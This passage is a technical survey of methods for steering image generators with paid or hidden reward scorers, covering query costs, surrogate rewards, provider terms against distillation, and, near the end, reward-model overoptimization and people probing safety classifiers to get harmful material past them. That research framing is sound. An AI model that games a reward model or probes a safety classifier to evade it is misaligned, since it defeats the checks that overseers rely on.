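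The difficulty is in step 2. With a sampler that adds noise, one half-finished array can lead to many different pictures. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, define the ideal value of such an array as a cost, which in terms of reward becomes

$$v_t(x_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta} \mid x_t\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the array and $x_0$ is a picture it may lead to. With $\beta = 0.5$, an array that leads to a score of 5 or 7 with equal probability has a value of 6.66, while one that always leads to 6 has a value of 6. The uncertain array has a higher value because later rounds can keep its good outcomes and drop the bad ones.

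Computing this value exactly would mean finishing the picture many times and scoring each result, so methods that use less compute score a single guess at the finished picture. As with Null-TTA, a guess from one pass of the network is unreliable early in sampling because it is a blurry average of many possible pictures. Running the sampler to the end without adding noise gives a clean picture, but only one of the many that could result.

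Yeh and colleagues measured the error of such guesses against the average score of 200 random completions. The standard deviation of the error for a 20-step completion was 0.40 when the array was almost pure noise and 0.08 near the end. A consistency model, which produces a finished picture in one step, took a tenth of the time, but its standard deviations were 0.49 and 0.17. The guesses are therefore least accurate in the early steps, which largely determine a picture's layout. Yeh and colleagues also show that a guess can be too high if the single completion lands on a sharp peak in the score, because the random completions around it will mostly score lower.

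FK-Steering, a sequential Monte Carlo method from 2025, did poorly for the number of queries it used when Schweiger and colleagues tested it. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reached an average ImageReward of 1.48 with 2,400 reward calls per prompt, while best-of-N reached 1.44 with 400. On HPSv2, best-of-N was slightly ahead, at 0.302 against 0.301. Schweiger and colleagues gave each method the same number of generator evaluations, which makes sense when the scorer is local and free. An API customer could save queries by resampling less often, but would lose some of the early pruning that the method is designed to provide.

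### Demon: combining noises by score

Yeh and colleagues' method, Demon, also scores the pictures that partly denoised arrays would lead to, but works on one picture at a time. (The name refers to Maxwell's demon, the imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones.) One denoising step works as follows:

1. The program draws $K$ random noises, usually 16, and uses each to take a trial step from the current array.
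2. It completes each trial without further noise, in 20 steps or with a consistency model, and the scorer rates the resulting pictures.
3. It subtracts the average of the $K$ scores from each score, divides by their standard deviation, and applies the function $\tanh$, which squeezes the result to between −1 and 1.
4. It multiplies each noise by its result, adds them up, and rescales the sum to the typical length of Gaussian noise.
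5. It takes the real step with this combined noise.

If four trials score 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 and 6.5, their weights are −0.79, −0.49, 0 and 0.92. The negative weights flip the sign of the first two noises, and combining the weighted noises in effect makes a new zeroth-order estimate at every denoising step.

Bad candidates are informative. When Yeh and colleagues put essentially all the weight on the best noise, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reached an aesthetic score of 7.11 with 16 noises and 64 steps, compared with 7.55 for the $\tanh$ version at the same settings. They prove that the $\tanh$ version always improves the expected score if the guesses are exact and the errors from taking steps of finite size are negligible.

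Their aesthetic results, for prompts naming animals, allow a comparison of queries and time on one RTX 3090 graphics card:

| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Queries per picture | Minutes | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 800 | More than 10 | About 6.5 |
| Demon, 16 noises, 16 steps | At most 256 | 5.0 | 6.72 |
| Demon, 16 noises, 32 steps | At most 512 | 9.7 | 7.07 |
| Demon, 16 noises, 64 steps | At most 1,024 | 18.7 | 7.39 |
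| Demon with consistency model, 16 noises, 64 steps | At most 1,024 | 5.0 | 7.27 |
| Demon, 64 noises, 64 steps | At most 4,096 | 79.1 | 8.57 |

Yeh and colleagues describe 6.5 as roughly the upper limit of random sampling. Demon passed it with less than a third of the queries. The query counts are maximums because the program stops steering once the remaining noise is too faint to change the picture visibly. One run with 16 noises and 128 steps used 1,424 queries instead of 2,048.

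In the table, Demon scores 7.27 in five minutes with the consistency model and 6.72 in the same time without it. But the consistency model version makes up to four times as many queries in that time. Ordinary Demon's slower completion reached 7.39 with the same maximum number of queries, so it is better for an API customer who pays per query. Yeh and colleagues also recommend the ordinary version when queries are the bottleneck and the consistency model when time is.

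Steering by the aesthetic score alone barely improved how well pictures matched their prompts. In another set of tests, with more imaginative prompts, it raised the aesthetic score from 5.34 to 7.35 but left ImageReward at about zero. Steering by a scaled sum of four scorers raised all four scores and beat best-of-N on each in the same computing time. In a survey, 101 people ranked pictures made with this combined reward well above those of the unsteered model.

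### Demon with commercial judges

Before their experiment with GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, Yeh and colleagues ran a larger one on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges. The judge compared the picture that the current array would lead to with the picture from one trial step, and chose the one that better suited one of the same four roles. The trial step got a reward of 0.5 if its picture was chosen and −0.5 if it wasn't.

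Each combination of two judges, two generators and four roles produced one picture, for 16 in total. PickScore scored 14 of them higher than the unsteered picture for their match to a short phrase such as "For education". The other two both used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and SDXL as the generator. This is good evidence, though from a small sample, that verdicts from a real API can steer a generator.

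If the judge steered each picture towards its role, the teacher's picture should score higher for "For education" than the artist's, researcher's and journalist's pictures do. The picture made for the role scored highest in only 6 of 16 cases, when chance would give 4. The judges' choices therefore seem to have improved the pictures generally, with little sign that they suited them to each role, although PickScore may be a poor test of such short phrases.

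This kind of steering takes many comparisons. With 16 noises and 32 steps, one picture can take up to 512. The GPT-4o experiment steered only the first 15 steps, but with up to about 32 comparisons per step, one illustration still took as many as 480 calls.

### Trust-region search

Schweiger and colleagues treat the generator and the scorer together as one black box and search only over the source noise. Every query therefore scores a finished picture, which avoids the problem of guessing. Their method, trust-region search, is a compromise between drawing new noises at random and refining the best one found so far. With a budget of 400 queries, it works like this:

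1. In the warm-up, the program spends 20% of the budget, or 80 queries, on independent noises.
2. It takes the 15 best as centres and places a box around each, initially 0.8 wide in every dimension. The numbers in the noise have a standard deviation of 1.
3. It proposes 20 new noises per round by making random changes within the boxes. For each proposal, it draws a probability between 10% and 90%, and changes each number in the noise with that probability.
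4. After the scorer has rated the pictures, a box that has produced improvements three times in a row becomes 1.5 times as wide. A box that has failed three times in a row shrinks by the same factor.
5. The program moves the boxes to the 15 best noises found so far, and the next round begins.

The masks in step 3 let the search make larger changes without ruining the picture. When Schweiger and colleagues changed most of the numbers, visible grain appeared once the box was about 1.6 wide, but pictures stayed coherent up to a width of 6.4 when they changed only 5%.

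The method moves all its boxes to the best noises overall, whereas TuRBO, the Bayesian optimization algorithm it is based on, keeps them separate. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, separate boxes did worse because they kept using queries on unpromising starting points.

Bayesian optimization normally fits a statistical model, or surrogate, to the scores collected so far and uses it to choose the next query. Schweiger and colleagues also depart from TuRBO by dropping the surrogate, which matters when the scorer is expensive. They found that surrogates didn't help meaningfully, because the score depends on the noise in a highly non-linear way that a few hundred samples can't reveal. In their tests, Fast Direct, which fits a surrogate, did worse with 420 queries than best-of-N did with 400. The finding applies to surrogates that predict a score from the source noise, not to those that predict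 it from the finished picture.

The main test used 200 prompts from DrawBench, a collection that includes counting and composition tasks. All the methods in this table except the unoptimised models made 400 reward calls per prompt:

| Method | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SD 1.5, HPSv2 | SDXL-Lightning, ImageReward | SDXL-Lightning, HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | −0.16 | 0.246 | 0.50 | 0.262 |
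| Best-of-N | 1.44 | 0.302 | 1.54 | 0.324 |
| Local search around one noise | 1.50 | 0.313 | 1.59 | 0.332 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 1.56 | 0.319 | 1.67 | 0.344 |
| Trust-region search, fixed box size | 1.60 | 0.318 | 1.64 | 0.333 |
| Trust-region search | 1.62 | 0.322 | 1.66 | 0.340 |

Schweiger and colleagues write that their method, trust-region search, is consistently better than every baseline, but in their own figures diagonal CMA-ES scores slightly higher on SDXL-Lightning with both scorers. CMA-ES is a general-purpose optimiser from 2001 that draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution, moves the centre towards the better half, and learns a separate step size for each number. The gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 in ImageReward have no error bars, so they don't settle which of the two is better. There is stronger evidence that trust-region search is reliable across tasks. In a test on designing molecules,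 it used nearly the same settings as for pictures and beat both CMA-ES and best-of-N, which did about equally well.

Best-of-N achieved between 74% and 90% of trust-region search's improvement over the unoptimised model, depending on the column, so most of the gain comes simply from scoring many pictures. Trust-region search is still worthwhile for someone who has already decided to use 400 queries on one picture, since it adds no queries and little computing time.

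Trust-region search needs a generator whose starting noise determines the picture. When Schweiger and colleagues used a sampler that adds noise at each step, the ImageReward score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 dropped from 1.62 to 1.52, because a small change in the starting noise no longer made a small change in the picture. The search also converges on variations of one picture, so it is better for someone who wants a single good picture than for someone who wants a varied set.

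### Several rewards at once

A customer may want pictures that are both attractive and faithful to the prompt, without knowing in advance how much of one to give up for the other. The obvious approach is to make a range of pictures, each with a different weighting of the two scores, and choose among them. *Sample Reward Soups* (2026) works out what this costs. Its basic method draws $N$ noises at each of $T$ denoising steps, estimates a slope from their scores, and moves the array along it. For $M$ rewards and $L$ weightings, the total number of queries is

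$$NTM(L - M + 1)$$

Each of the $M$ images guided by a single reward requires $NT$ queries. Each of the $L-M$ images guided by a mixture of rewards requires $NTM$, because every scorer evaluates every candidate. With $N=30$ noises, $T=50$ steps, $M=2$ rewards and $L=11$ weightings, the total is 30,000 queries.

*Sample Reward Soups* reduces the number of queries by sharing scores between pictures. All the pictures start from the same noise, so their arrays are nearly identical in the early steps, and a slope measured on one is roughly right for the others. For the first 20 steps, the program estimates slopes only for the pictures that follow a single reward. For a half-and-half mixture of two rewards, it averages their slopes and corrects for the distance between the arrays. After that, the arrays differ too much for this to work, and each mixture needs its own queries. In the example, the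 first 20 steps take 1,200 queries and the last 30 take 18,000, a total of 19,200, or about 1,745 per picture.

In experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method matched the weighted approach's quality and range of trade-offs with 1.8 times fewer queries for two pairs of rewards and 2.7 times fewer for a third. All the scorers ran locally. With commercial APIs, a candidate that needs two scores would incur two fees, and the scorers' different scales would make the weights harder to choose.

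### Avoiding bad outputs, and what theory guarantees

The methods so far try to raise the average or best score. Someone deploying a generator may care more about how bad its worst outputs are. Liang and Yu therefore add the average score of the worst outputs, for example the worst fifth, to the alignment objective. They show that the problem reduces to finding a single threshold between acceptable and bad scores. If the objective includes only the worst fifth, each point of score below the threshold counts five times, and improvements above it don't count. An ordinary sampler can then use these modified scores.

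Their main experiments use SVDD, a sampler that proposes several candidates at each denoising step and chooses among them according to their estimated values. A small network, trained beforehand on partly denoised arrays and the scores of the images they led to, estimates these values. Most queries to the scorer therefore happen before generation, and their results are reused for many images.

For the prompt "cat" on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method clearly improved compressibility, a reward that favours small image files. The average for the worst fifth of images rose from −123.4 to −89.7 with ordinary SVDD and to −78.4 with the risk-averse version. The aesthetic score barely changed. Its overall average rose from 5.88 to 5.92 with ordinary SVDD and to 5.93 with the risk-averse version, while the average for the worst fifth rose from 5.46 to 5.52 and 5.53, respectively.

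Liang and Yu also prove how many scored samples are enough to bring the sampler close to its ideal distribution. They measure closeness by total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event, which is at most 1. For the ordinary objective, their bound is

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2\beta}\,\sqrt{T}\;\varepsilon$$

where $R$ is the width of the range of possible scores, $T$ is the number of denoising steps, and $\varepsilon$ is the error in the estimated values. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

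The exponential makes the guarantee very sensitive to the scorer's range. With 50 steps, $\beta = 1$ and a target of 0.1, a safety classifier with scores between 0 and 1 requires $\varepsilon$ to be about 0.01, so $1/\varepsilon^2$ is about 9,200. For an aesthetic scorer that ranges from 1 to 10, $\varepsilon$ must be 0.0000035, and $1/\varepsilon^2$ is about 80 billion. If the objective is the average of the worst fifth, the exponent becomes five times as large, and a further term accounts for the error in the threshold.

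The proof also assumes that scores are bounded, that the class of functions used to estimate values contains the correct one, and that the sampler chooses among candidates exactly in proportion to the ideal probabilities. Real samplers choose from only a handful of candidates, a case Liang and Yu leave to future work. The proof also treats the score as a fixed function of the picture, so it doesn't cover a judge that gives the same picture different scores. For now, an API customer can use the theory to see which quantities matter, but not to decide how many queries to buy.

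### Queries per output, and when training is cheaper

If a training run takes $Q$ queries, searching takes $q$ per output, and the trained generator still uses $q'$ per output, the two cost the same number of queries after

$$\frac{Q}{q - q'}$$

outputs. The table assumes that the trained generator needs no further queries. It uses two training costs from the previous section: the 50,000 queries of DDPO's aesthetic experiment, and the estimated 1.4 million for a run as long as Flow-GRPO's on GenEval.

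| Method | Queries per finished output | Break-even, 50,000-query training | Break-even, 1.4-million-query training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 3,125 outputs | 87,500 outputs |
| Demon, 16 noises, 16 steps | Up to 256 | 195 | 5,469 |
| Best-of-400 or trust-region search | 400 | 125 | 3,500 |
| Demon, 16 noises, 64 steps | Up to 1,024 | 49 | 1,367 |
| Sample Reward Soups, two rewards, 11 pictures | About 1,745 | – | – |
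| FK-Steering, as tested | 2,400 | 21 | 583 |

(The row for Sample Reward Soups has no break-even points because training for a range of trade-offs would take at least one run per reward.)

Most of these comparisons are between results of different quality, but in one the quality is nearly equal. On animal prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 queries, and Demon reached 7.39 with 16 noises and 64 steps. Demon uses fewer queries for fewer than about 49 such pictures, while training uses far fewer for thousands. But the trained generator has learned from 45 animal prompts and one scorer, whereas Demon can start on a new prompt or scorer immediately.

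Waiting time can matter as much as the number of queries. Demon can't take its next step until all the scores for the current one arrive. If a commercial judge takes five seconds to reply, 64 steps add more than five minutes, even when the 16 queries in each step run in parallel. Trust-region search splits 400 queries into 20 rounds, while best-of-N can send all its queries in one.

Training and search also combine well. A customer can train the generator on a modest number of stored scores and then pick the best of four outputs for each picture. If training takes 20,000 queries and the alternative is a 400-query search for each picture, the combination uses fewer queries in total from about 51 pictures onward (20,000 / (400 − 4)).

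## Can an open model stand in for the hidden scorer?

A developer can use the scores bought from an API to train an open model to imitate the hidden scorer. This surrogate reward runs on the developer's own machines, costs nothing to query and has a gradient. Unlike the surrogates that failed in trust-region search, those in this section take the picture itself or its compressed array as input, and they usually start from a network already trained on images.

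### Fitting and refreshing a surrogate

1. The generator makes several pictures for each of many prompts.
2. The API scores them, and the developer stores pairs of a higher-scoring picture $y_w$ and a lower-scoring one $y_l$.
3. The developer fits the surrogate $s$ to the pairs by minimising $-\log\sigma(s(y_w)-s(y_l))$, the Bradley–Terry loss that also trains ordinary reward models.
4. Backpropagation carries the surrogate's gradient into the generator, as it would with an open scorer.
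5. The changed generator makes new pictures, the API scores some of them, and the developer updates the surrogate before returning to step 4.

Rankings are enough for step 3 because the zero point and scale of the hidden scorer are arbitrary. Step 5 is needed because training moves the generator towards pictures that the surrogate rates highly, including those it overrates. The old pairs contain few such pictures, so only new scores can correct these errors.

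A surrogate can predict scores accurately and still have gradients that point the generator in the wrong direction. Suppose a picture has one adjustable number $x$ between 0 and 10, and the hidden scorer returns $r(x) = x$. The surrogate has learned $s(x) = x + 0.05\sin(40x)$. Its error never exceeds 0.05, and it ranks at least 98% of random pairs correctly. But its slope is $1 + 2\cos(40x)$, which is negative for a third of the values of $x$.

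| $x$ | True score | Surrogate score | True slope | Surrogate slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.935 | 1 | 2.99 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.030 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.022 | 1 | −1.00 |
| 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.010 | 1 | 0.98 |

A developer who starts at 1.02 and takes small steps up the surrogate's slope ends at 0.995 and stays there. The surrogate's score rises from 1.022 to 1.038, while the true score falls. In general, a ripple of height $a$ and wavelength $w$ changes the slope by up to $2\pi a/w$, so even a tiny error can badly distort the slope if it varies quickly. Testing the surrogate on held-out scores measures $a$ but not $w$.

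The surrogate's errors do less damage when many pictures share an update. The ripples cancel when averaged over all $x$ from 0 to 10, so the surrogate's average slope is 0.996, almost exactly right. A surrogate may therefore be good enough to train a generator on thousands of pictures but too unreliable to optimise the noise of a single one. Errors that point the same way in every picture, such as a bias toward one texture, don't cancel.

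A developer can test the surrogate's gradient directly by moving 100 pictures a short way along it and getting their true scores from the API before and after, which takes 200 queries. If the true score rises in only about half the cases, the gradient is useless, however well the surrogate predicts scores. The steps need to be large enough that the API's rounding doesn't hide the change in score.

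### Why two-step generators need a gradient

Surrogates have been most useful for very fast generators, on which policy gradients work badly. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) studies latent consistency models (LCMs), which learn to map a noisy array directly to a clean one. The paper's LCM makes a 1024 × 1024 picture in two steps, which take about 0.15 seconds. The generator turns the source noise into a rough picture, the sampler adds fresh noise, and the generator cleans up the result.

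DDPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier, needs the probability of each denoising step. The final step adds no noise, so it has only one possible outcome and no probability to differentiate. Leaving out that step would matter little in a 50-step sampler, but here it is half the process. The generator also explores very little, because the noise added in the middle is the only source of variety for a given starting array.

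The final step also has to remove a lot of noise at once, so slightly different inputs can lead to very different pictures. Jia and colleagues mixed 1% of fresh noise into the final step's input and measured how much ImageReward changed per unit of change in the input. This sensitivity grew with the amount of noise the step had to remove. A policy gradient credits a picture's score to the random push it received, but when almost the same push would have produced a much worse picture, that credit is mostly chance. Many-step samplers spread the same sensitivity over many steps that each remove less noise.

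Methods derived from DPO avoid the policy gradient but are poorly suited to one-step generators. Diffusion-DPO, the adaptation of DPO to diffusion models, uses the ordinary denoising loss, reweighted to favour the better picture. That loss trains the network to predict the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced a noisy input. This works when the generator takes many small steps, but a one-step generator outputs the average itself, which is blurry.

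### LaSRO

Jia and colleagues' method, LaSRO, trains the generator through a surrogate made from part of a pretrained diffusion model with a small scoring head on top. The surrogate takes the compressed array as input, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the decoder. Surrogates built on the vision-language models CLIP and BLIP did worse.

The surrogate first learns from the untrained generator's pictures for 30,000 steps, with one pair from the rough pictures and one from the finished ones at each step. Then LaSRO alternates between two kinds of update:

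- The generator moves along the surrogate's gradient, which reaches both of its steps, including the one without noise. The loss originally used to train the LCM stays in the objective to keep the pictures realistic.
- The true scorer rates the new pictures, and the surrogate trains on the resulting pairs.

LaSRO alternates single updates to the surrogate and the generator when ImageReward is the target. With a coarser reward, the average of yes-or-no answers about objects and their attributes, the surrogate gets 20 updates for every 10 of the generator's. LaSRO also subtracts a running average from the surrogate's scores, divides by the gap between that average and the 90th percentile, and caps the result at 1. Images above the cap give no gradient, so the generator isn't trained to push them into regions where the surrogate has seen few examples.

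The main test measured ImageReward on prompts from a different collection than the training prompts. All the methods in the table had the same starting generator and used two sampling steps, and none used ImageReward's gradient:

| Training | ImageReward | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | – |
| PSO, a variant of Diffusion-DPO | 0.821 | 0.040 |
| RLCM, a variant of DDPO | 0.830 | 0.049 |
| GORS-LCM, which trains on the best of six pictures | 0.836 | 0.055 |
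| LaSRO | 0.998 | 0.217 |

LaSRO's gain is about four times the next best. The trained generator scores 0.946 in a single step, well above the original's score in two. Jia and colleagues tuned the rival methods themselves and chose each method's checkpoint by FID, a measure of how closely a set of pictures resembles a reference set, so no method could win just by sacrificing image quality for a higher score. But they used no human raters, and ImageReward was both the training target and the test.

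Replacing LaSRO's surrogate with ImageReward's true gradient gave worse results, perhaps partly because the surrogate tolerates noise well. LaSRO still worked fairly well when noise was added to the true scores, which suggests that the surrogate smooths out some of the scorer's irregularities. As with ZeNO, a scorer's exact gradient isn't always the best direction for a fast generator.

LaSRO doesn't save queries. Each pair needs at least two scored pictures, so training on two pairs at each of 30,000 steps requires at least 120,000 scores before the generator's first update, even with only one prompt per step. With a local copy of ImageReward, this takes only computing time. At one API query per second, it would take about 33 hours, and each later refresh would need more queries.

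In the same experiments, Jia and colleagues needed fewer scores for the yes-or-no reward because they started from the surrogate that had already learned ImageReward and trained it for only 2,000 more steps. If each step uses one prompt, with six rough and six finished pictures, that takes 24,000 scores. An API customer could similarly train a surrogate on a free open scorer first, then buy scores only to correct it.

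### TDM-R1

*TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate for generators that take four steps. The generator adds no noise between steps, so each half-finished array leads to exactly one picture, and that picture's score is also the correct score for the array. The surrogate can therefore learn to score all four stages without the guesswork that limits sequential Monte Carlo steering and Demon.

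The surrogate is a diffusion model. As in DPO, its reward is a scaled log-ratio of the probabilities that a trained model and a reference model give to an array. In each round, the true scorer rates a group of pictures for one prompt. The program splits the group into pictures that score above and below the average, gives more weight to those far from it, and trains the surrogate to prefer the higher-scoring set. It then updates the generator using the surrogate's gradient, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original many-step model.

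The target in the main experiment was GenEval, which has no gradient. The other columns are for scorers that took no part in training:

| Model | Network evaluations per picture | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80 | 0.63 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| With Flow-GRPO | 80 | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| With DGPO | 80 | 0.97 | 5.31 | 1.08 |
| Four-step version, before training | 4 | 0.61 | 5.41 | 0.99 |
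| Four-step version, TDM-R1 | 4 | 0.92 | 5.42 | 1.11 |

Object placement improved the most, with its score rising from 0.23 to 0.93. The many-step models still do slightly better on GenEval, but they need 20 times as many network evaluations and lost some of their aesthetic score. In a separate run that rewarded legible lettering, accuracy rose from 55% to 95%. Luo and colleagues also trained a four-step version of Z-Image, a six-billion-parameter model, on the scorer HPSv3 without using its gradient. Their version scored 9.90, compared with 9.13 for the official four-step version and 7.32 for the original at 100 evaluations.

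TDM-R1 tested how much refreshing the surrogate matters by freezing one that had already finished training. With the frozen surrogate, the generator improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. One possible explanation the paper gives is that the frozen surrogate had learned from another model's pictures, which differ from those of a four-step generator. Refreshing requires the true scorer to rate every new group, so TDM-R1, like LaSRO, depends on the API until training ends.

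### Mixing open scorers with a few bought scores

A customer who can get only a few dozen scores can't train a surrogate network from them. But several open scorers already exist, and each probably agrees with the hidden one to some extent. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) use a small labelled set to learn how to combine them. Their method, MARTINI, fits a function $g(R)$ to the hidden scores or rankings, where $R$ is the list of scores that the open models give an output. The function can be a weighted sum or a small neural network. MARTINI then uses $g(R)$ to steer the generator and never queries the hidden scorer again.

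A weighted sum of four scorers has only four weights and a constant to learn, which is why so few labels can be enough. It also adds no rapid fluctuations beyond those it inherits from the four scorers.

The limit is in what the open scorers can detect. Let $\mu(R)$ be the average hidden score of all outputs that receive the open scores $R$. The mean squared error of any mixture is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(R)-r)^2\big] = \bar v + \mathbb{E}\big[(g(R)-\mu(R))^2\big]$$

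where $\bar v$ is the variance of the hidden score that remains, on average, once the open scores are known. Suppose none of the open scorers notices spelling, and the hidden one gives 8 to a poster with correct lettering and 4 to an otherwise identical misspelt one. If both kinds are equally common, the best prediction for either is 6, and $\bar v$ for such posters is 4. More labels improve the second term only. Reducing $\bar v$ takes another scorer, one that reads the lettering.

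This error carries over to the aligned generator. When $\beta$ is large in the alignment objective given at the beginning, the generator moves only a little. In that case, if the mixture's average matches the hidden score's, the KL divergence between the ideal generator and the one aligned to the mixture is approximately the mean squared error divided by $2\beta^2$. For stronger alignment, Sargood and colleagues report experiments but no such guarantee.

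The image experiments used a mixture of HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore and CLIP, with Skywork-VL-Reward, an open seven-billion-parameter model, as the hidden scorer. For each combination of an image class and a prompt, the mixture was learned from either 32 scores or 128 rankings. Over seven combinations, the gap between the average hidden score of the generated pictures and that of the ideal generator was 7.51 without steering. It fell to 2.73 with equal weights, 2.57 with the best single scorer, 1.71 with the mixture learned from rankings, and 1.27 with the mixture learned from scores.

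Equal weights, which take no queries to set, did better than the mixture learned from scores on a measure that also counts lost variety (0.238 against 0.359, lower is better). The count of 32 scores also understates how many are needed, because Sargood and colleagues chose the steering strength for every method by comparing its pictures with reference pictures that the hidden scorer had rated. They leave open how to choose the strength without those reference pictures.

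### What the providers' terms forbid

All these methods use a scorer's replies to develop another model, and the main commercial providers restrict that by contract. Under OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, as it stood in mid-2025, a business customer may not reverse engineer the services. The customer also may not use output to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services", except under a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's consumer terms also ban using output to develop competing models, and they forbid extracting output automatically, which rules out scripted scoring through an ordinary ChatGPT account. Google's terms for the Gemini API bar customers from using it to develop competing models.

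An older version of OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) included an exception that allowed customers to use output to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data". A surrogate that sorts pictures into better and worse plausibly fits that description. But the same terms prohibited "model extraction or stealing attacks", and a surrogate trained to reproduce a judge's scores is hard to distinguish from an extracted copy of the judge's scoring ability. The exception also doesn't clearly cover the image generator that the developer then trains against the surrogate. Customers need to check how the version they signed defines the exception and its conditions.

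Anthropic restricts what customers may use its services for. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry in a database of online terms, quotes Anthropic's Commercial Terms, which forbid customers to use the services to develop a rival product, expressly including training "competing AI models". The terms also forbid reverse engineering or duplicating the services, and Anthropic's *K12 terms*, for schools, have the same wording. The customer owns the outputs, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, an analysis of the version effective from June 2025, but owning a score doesn't settle whether the customer may train on it.

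These clauses are not limited to surrogates. A developer who feeds a judge's scores directly into GRPO, or uses them to build preference pairs for DPO, is also using output to develop a model. Best-of-N and trust-region search only select among finished outputs, so they seem to fall outside the ban on developing competing models, though other clauses may still apply. A company that trains a narrow model for its own use, in a market where the provider sells nothing, also has a good case that it isn't competing.

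Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives one provider's reasons. The company accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, obtained through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says DeepSeek used some of its more than 150,000 exchanges to have Claude grade against rubrics, which "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges were for grading, and the post includes no data that outsiders could use to check the attribution.

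Anthropic argues that such training lets competitors acquire abilities for a fraction of the development cost and undermines export controls. It also argues that the resulting models probably lack the original's safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development. It calls distillation, training one model on another's outputs, legitimate in itself, and AI companies routinely distill their own models.

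Researchers can reasonably object to applying these arguments to scorers. A surrogate that only returns a number can't explain how to make a weapon, so the concern about safeguards is much weaker than for a copied chatbot, although a generator trained on good grades does gain ability from them. "Compete" is also a vague limit when a provider sells text, code and image generation, since almost any general-purpose generator could count. The restrictions can also make results harder to reproduce. Releasing a fixed surrogate would let others repeat a published experiment after the commercial judge it relied on has changed, but researchers who can't tell whether the terms allow this may decide not to. The providers' strongest reply is that the judgement in a judge's grades was expensive to build, and a fixed fee per query doesn't cover an unlimited supply of imitations.

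### Replacing the scorer altogether

A developer who wants neither the queries nor the contract can train on an open scorer instead. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, turn ordinary open vision-language models into scorers without any preference data. Their reward, SpectraReward, measures how easily the model could recover the prompt from the picture. If the prompt $x$ consists of $T$ tokens, the reward of picture $y$ is

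$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\,y)$$

Suppose the prompt is for two cats. If the picture shows two cats, the model might give the word "two" a probability of 60%, whose logarithm is −0.51. If it shows five, the probability might be 10%, whose logarithm is −2.30, while the probabilities of the other words hardly change. Some words are easy to guess without any picture, but that adds the same amount to the score of every picture for the prompt, so subtracting the group average in GRPO-style training removes it.

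The score has to come from a model that reports the probability of a text supplied by the user, so an API that returns only its own replies can't provide it. Huang and colleagues compared it with the usual ways of questioning a judge. They trained BAGEL, an open model that can both interpret and generate pictures, and tested it on GenEval and on the short prompts of TIIF-Bench, another test of prompt-following:

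| Reward | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 |
| A mark from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the picture shows the prompt | 83.1 | 77.4 |
| Probability of the prompt | 89.5 | 85.1 |

Training on scores from 1 to 5 made the generator worse, so how a developer gets a score from a model can matter more than which model they use. Larger scorers were not reliably better either. With SpectraReward, BAGEL reached 88.3 on GenEval when scored by a Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion parameters, 86.8 when scored by one with 235 billion, and 89.5 when it scored its own pictures. Huang and colleagues suggest that a scorer works better when it reads pictures in the same way as the generator makes them, but differences of one or two points are weak evidence for that.

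Their training runs used score-only reinforcement learning for 380 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 pictures per prompt. Using a commercial judge would have required a paid request for each of the 194,560 pictures.

SpectraReward measures whether a picture shows what the prompt asked for. It isn't designed to measure beauty, and it can't predict the output of a particular platform's safety classifier. A developer who has to satisfy that classifier can train on open scorers and use the classifier only to choose each picture from a few finished candidates. This takes a handful of queries per picture and doesn't train any model on the provider's responses.

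## Does hiding a scorer protect it from being gamed?

Keeping a scorer closed plausibly makes it harder to game. Every learned scorer gives high scores to some bad outputs, and anyone who has its weights can search for those outputs privately and for free. The same search through an API may take thousands of paid queries, and the provider can monitor them and block an account that sends a long run of near-identical ones. Slowing the search is useful for a deployed safety classifier, because some of the people who probe it want to get harmful material past it.

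Most gaming of reward models is unintentional, though. When a developer trains a generator to raise a score, training reinforces any output that raises it, including outputs that exploit flaws in the scorer that neither the developer nor the provider knew about. Hiding the scorer would prevent this only if finding those flaws required its weights or gradient.

### Scores alone are enough

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when developers optimize a language model too much for a high reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called its score the gold reward.

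1. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those choices.
3. The researchers optimised a language model against a proxy, either by best-of-N or by PPO, a policy-gradient method.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model, which had played no part in step 3.

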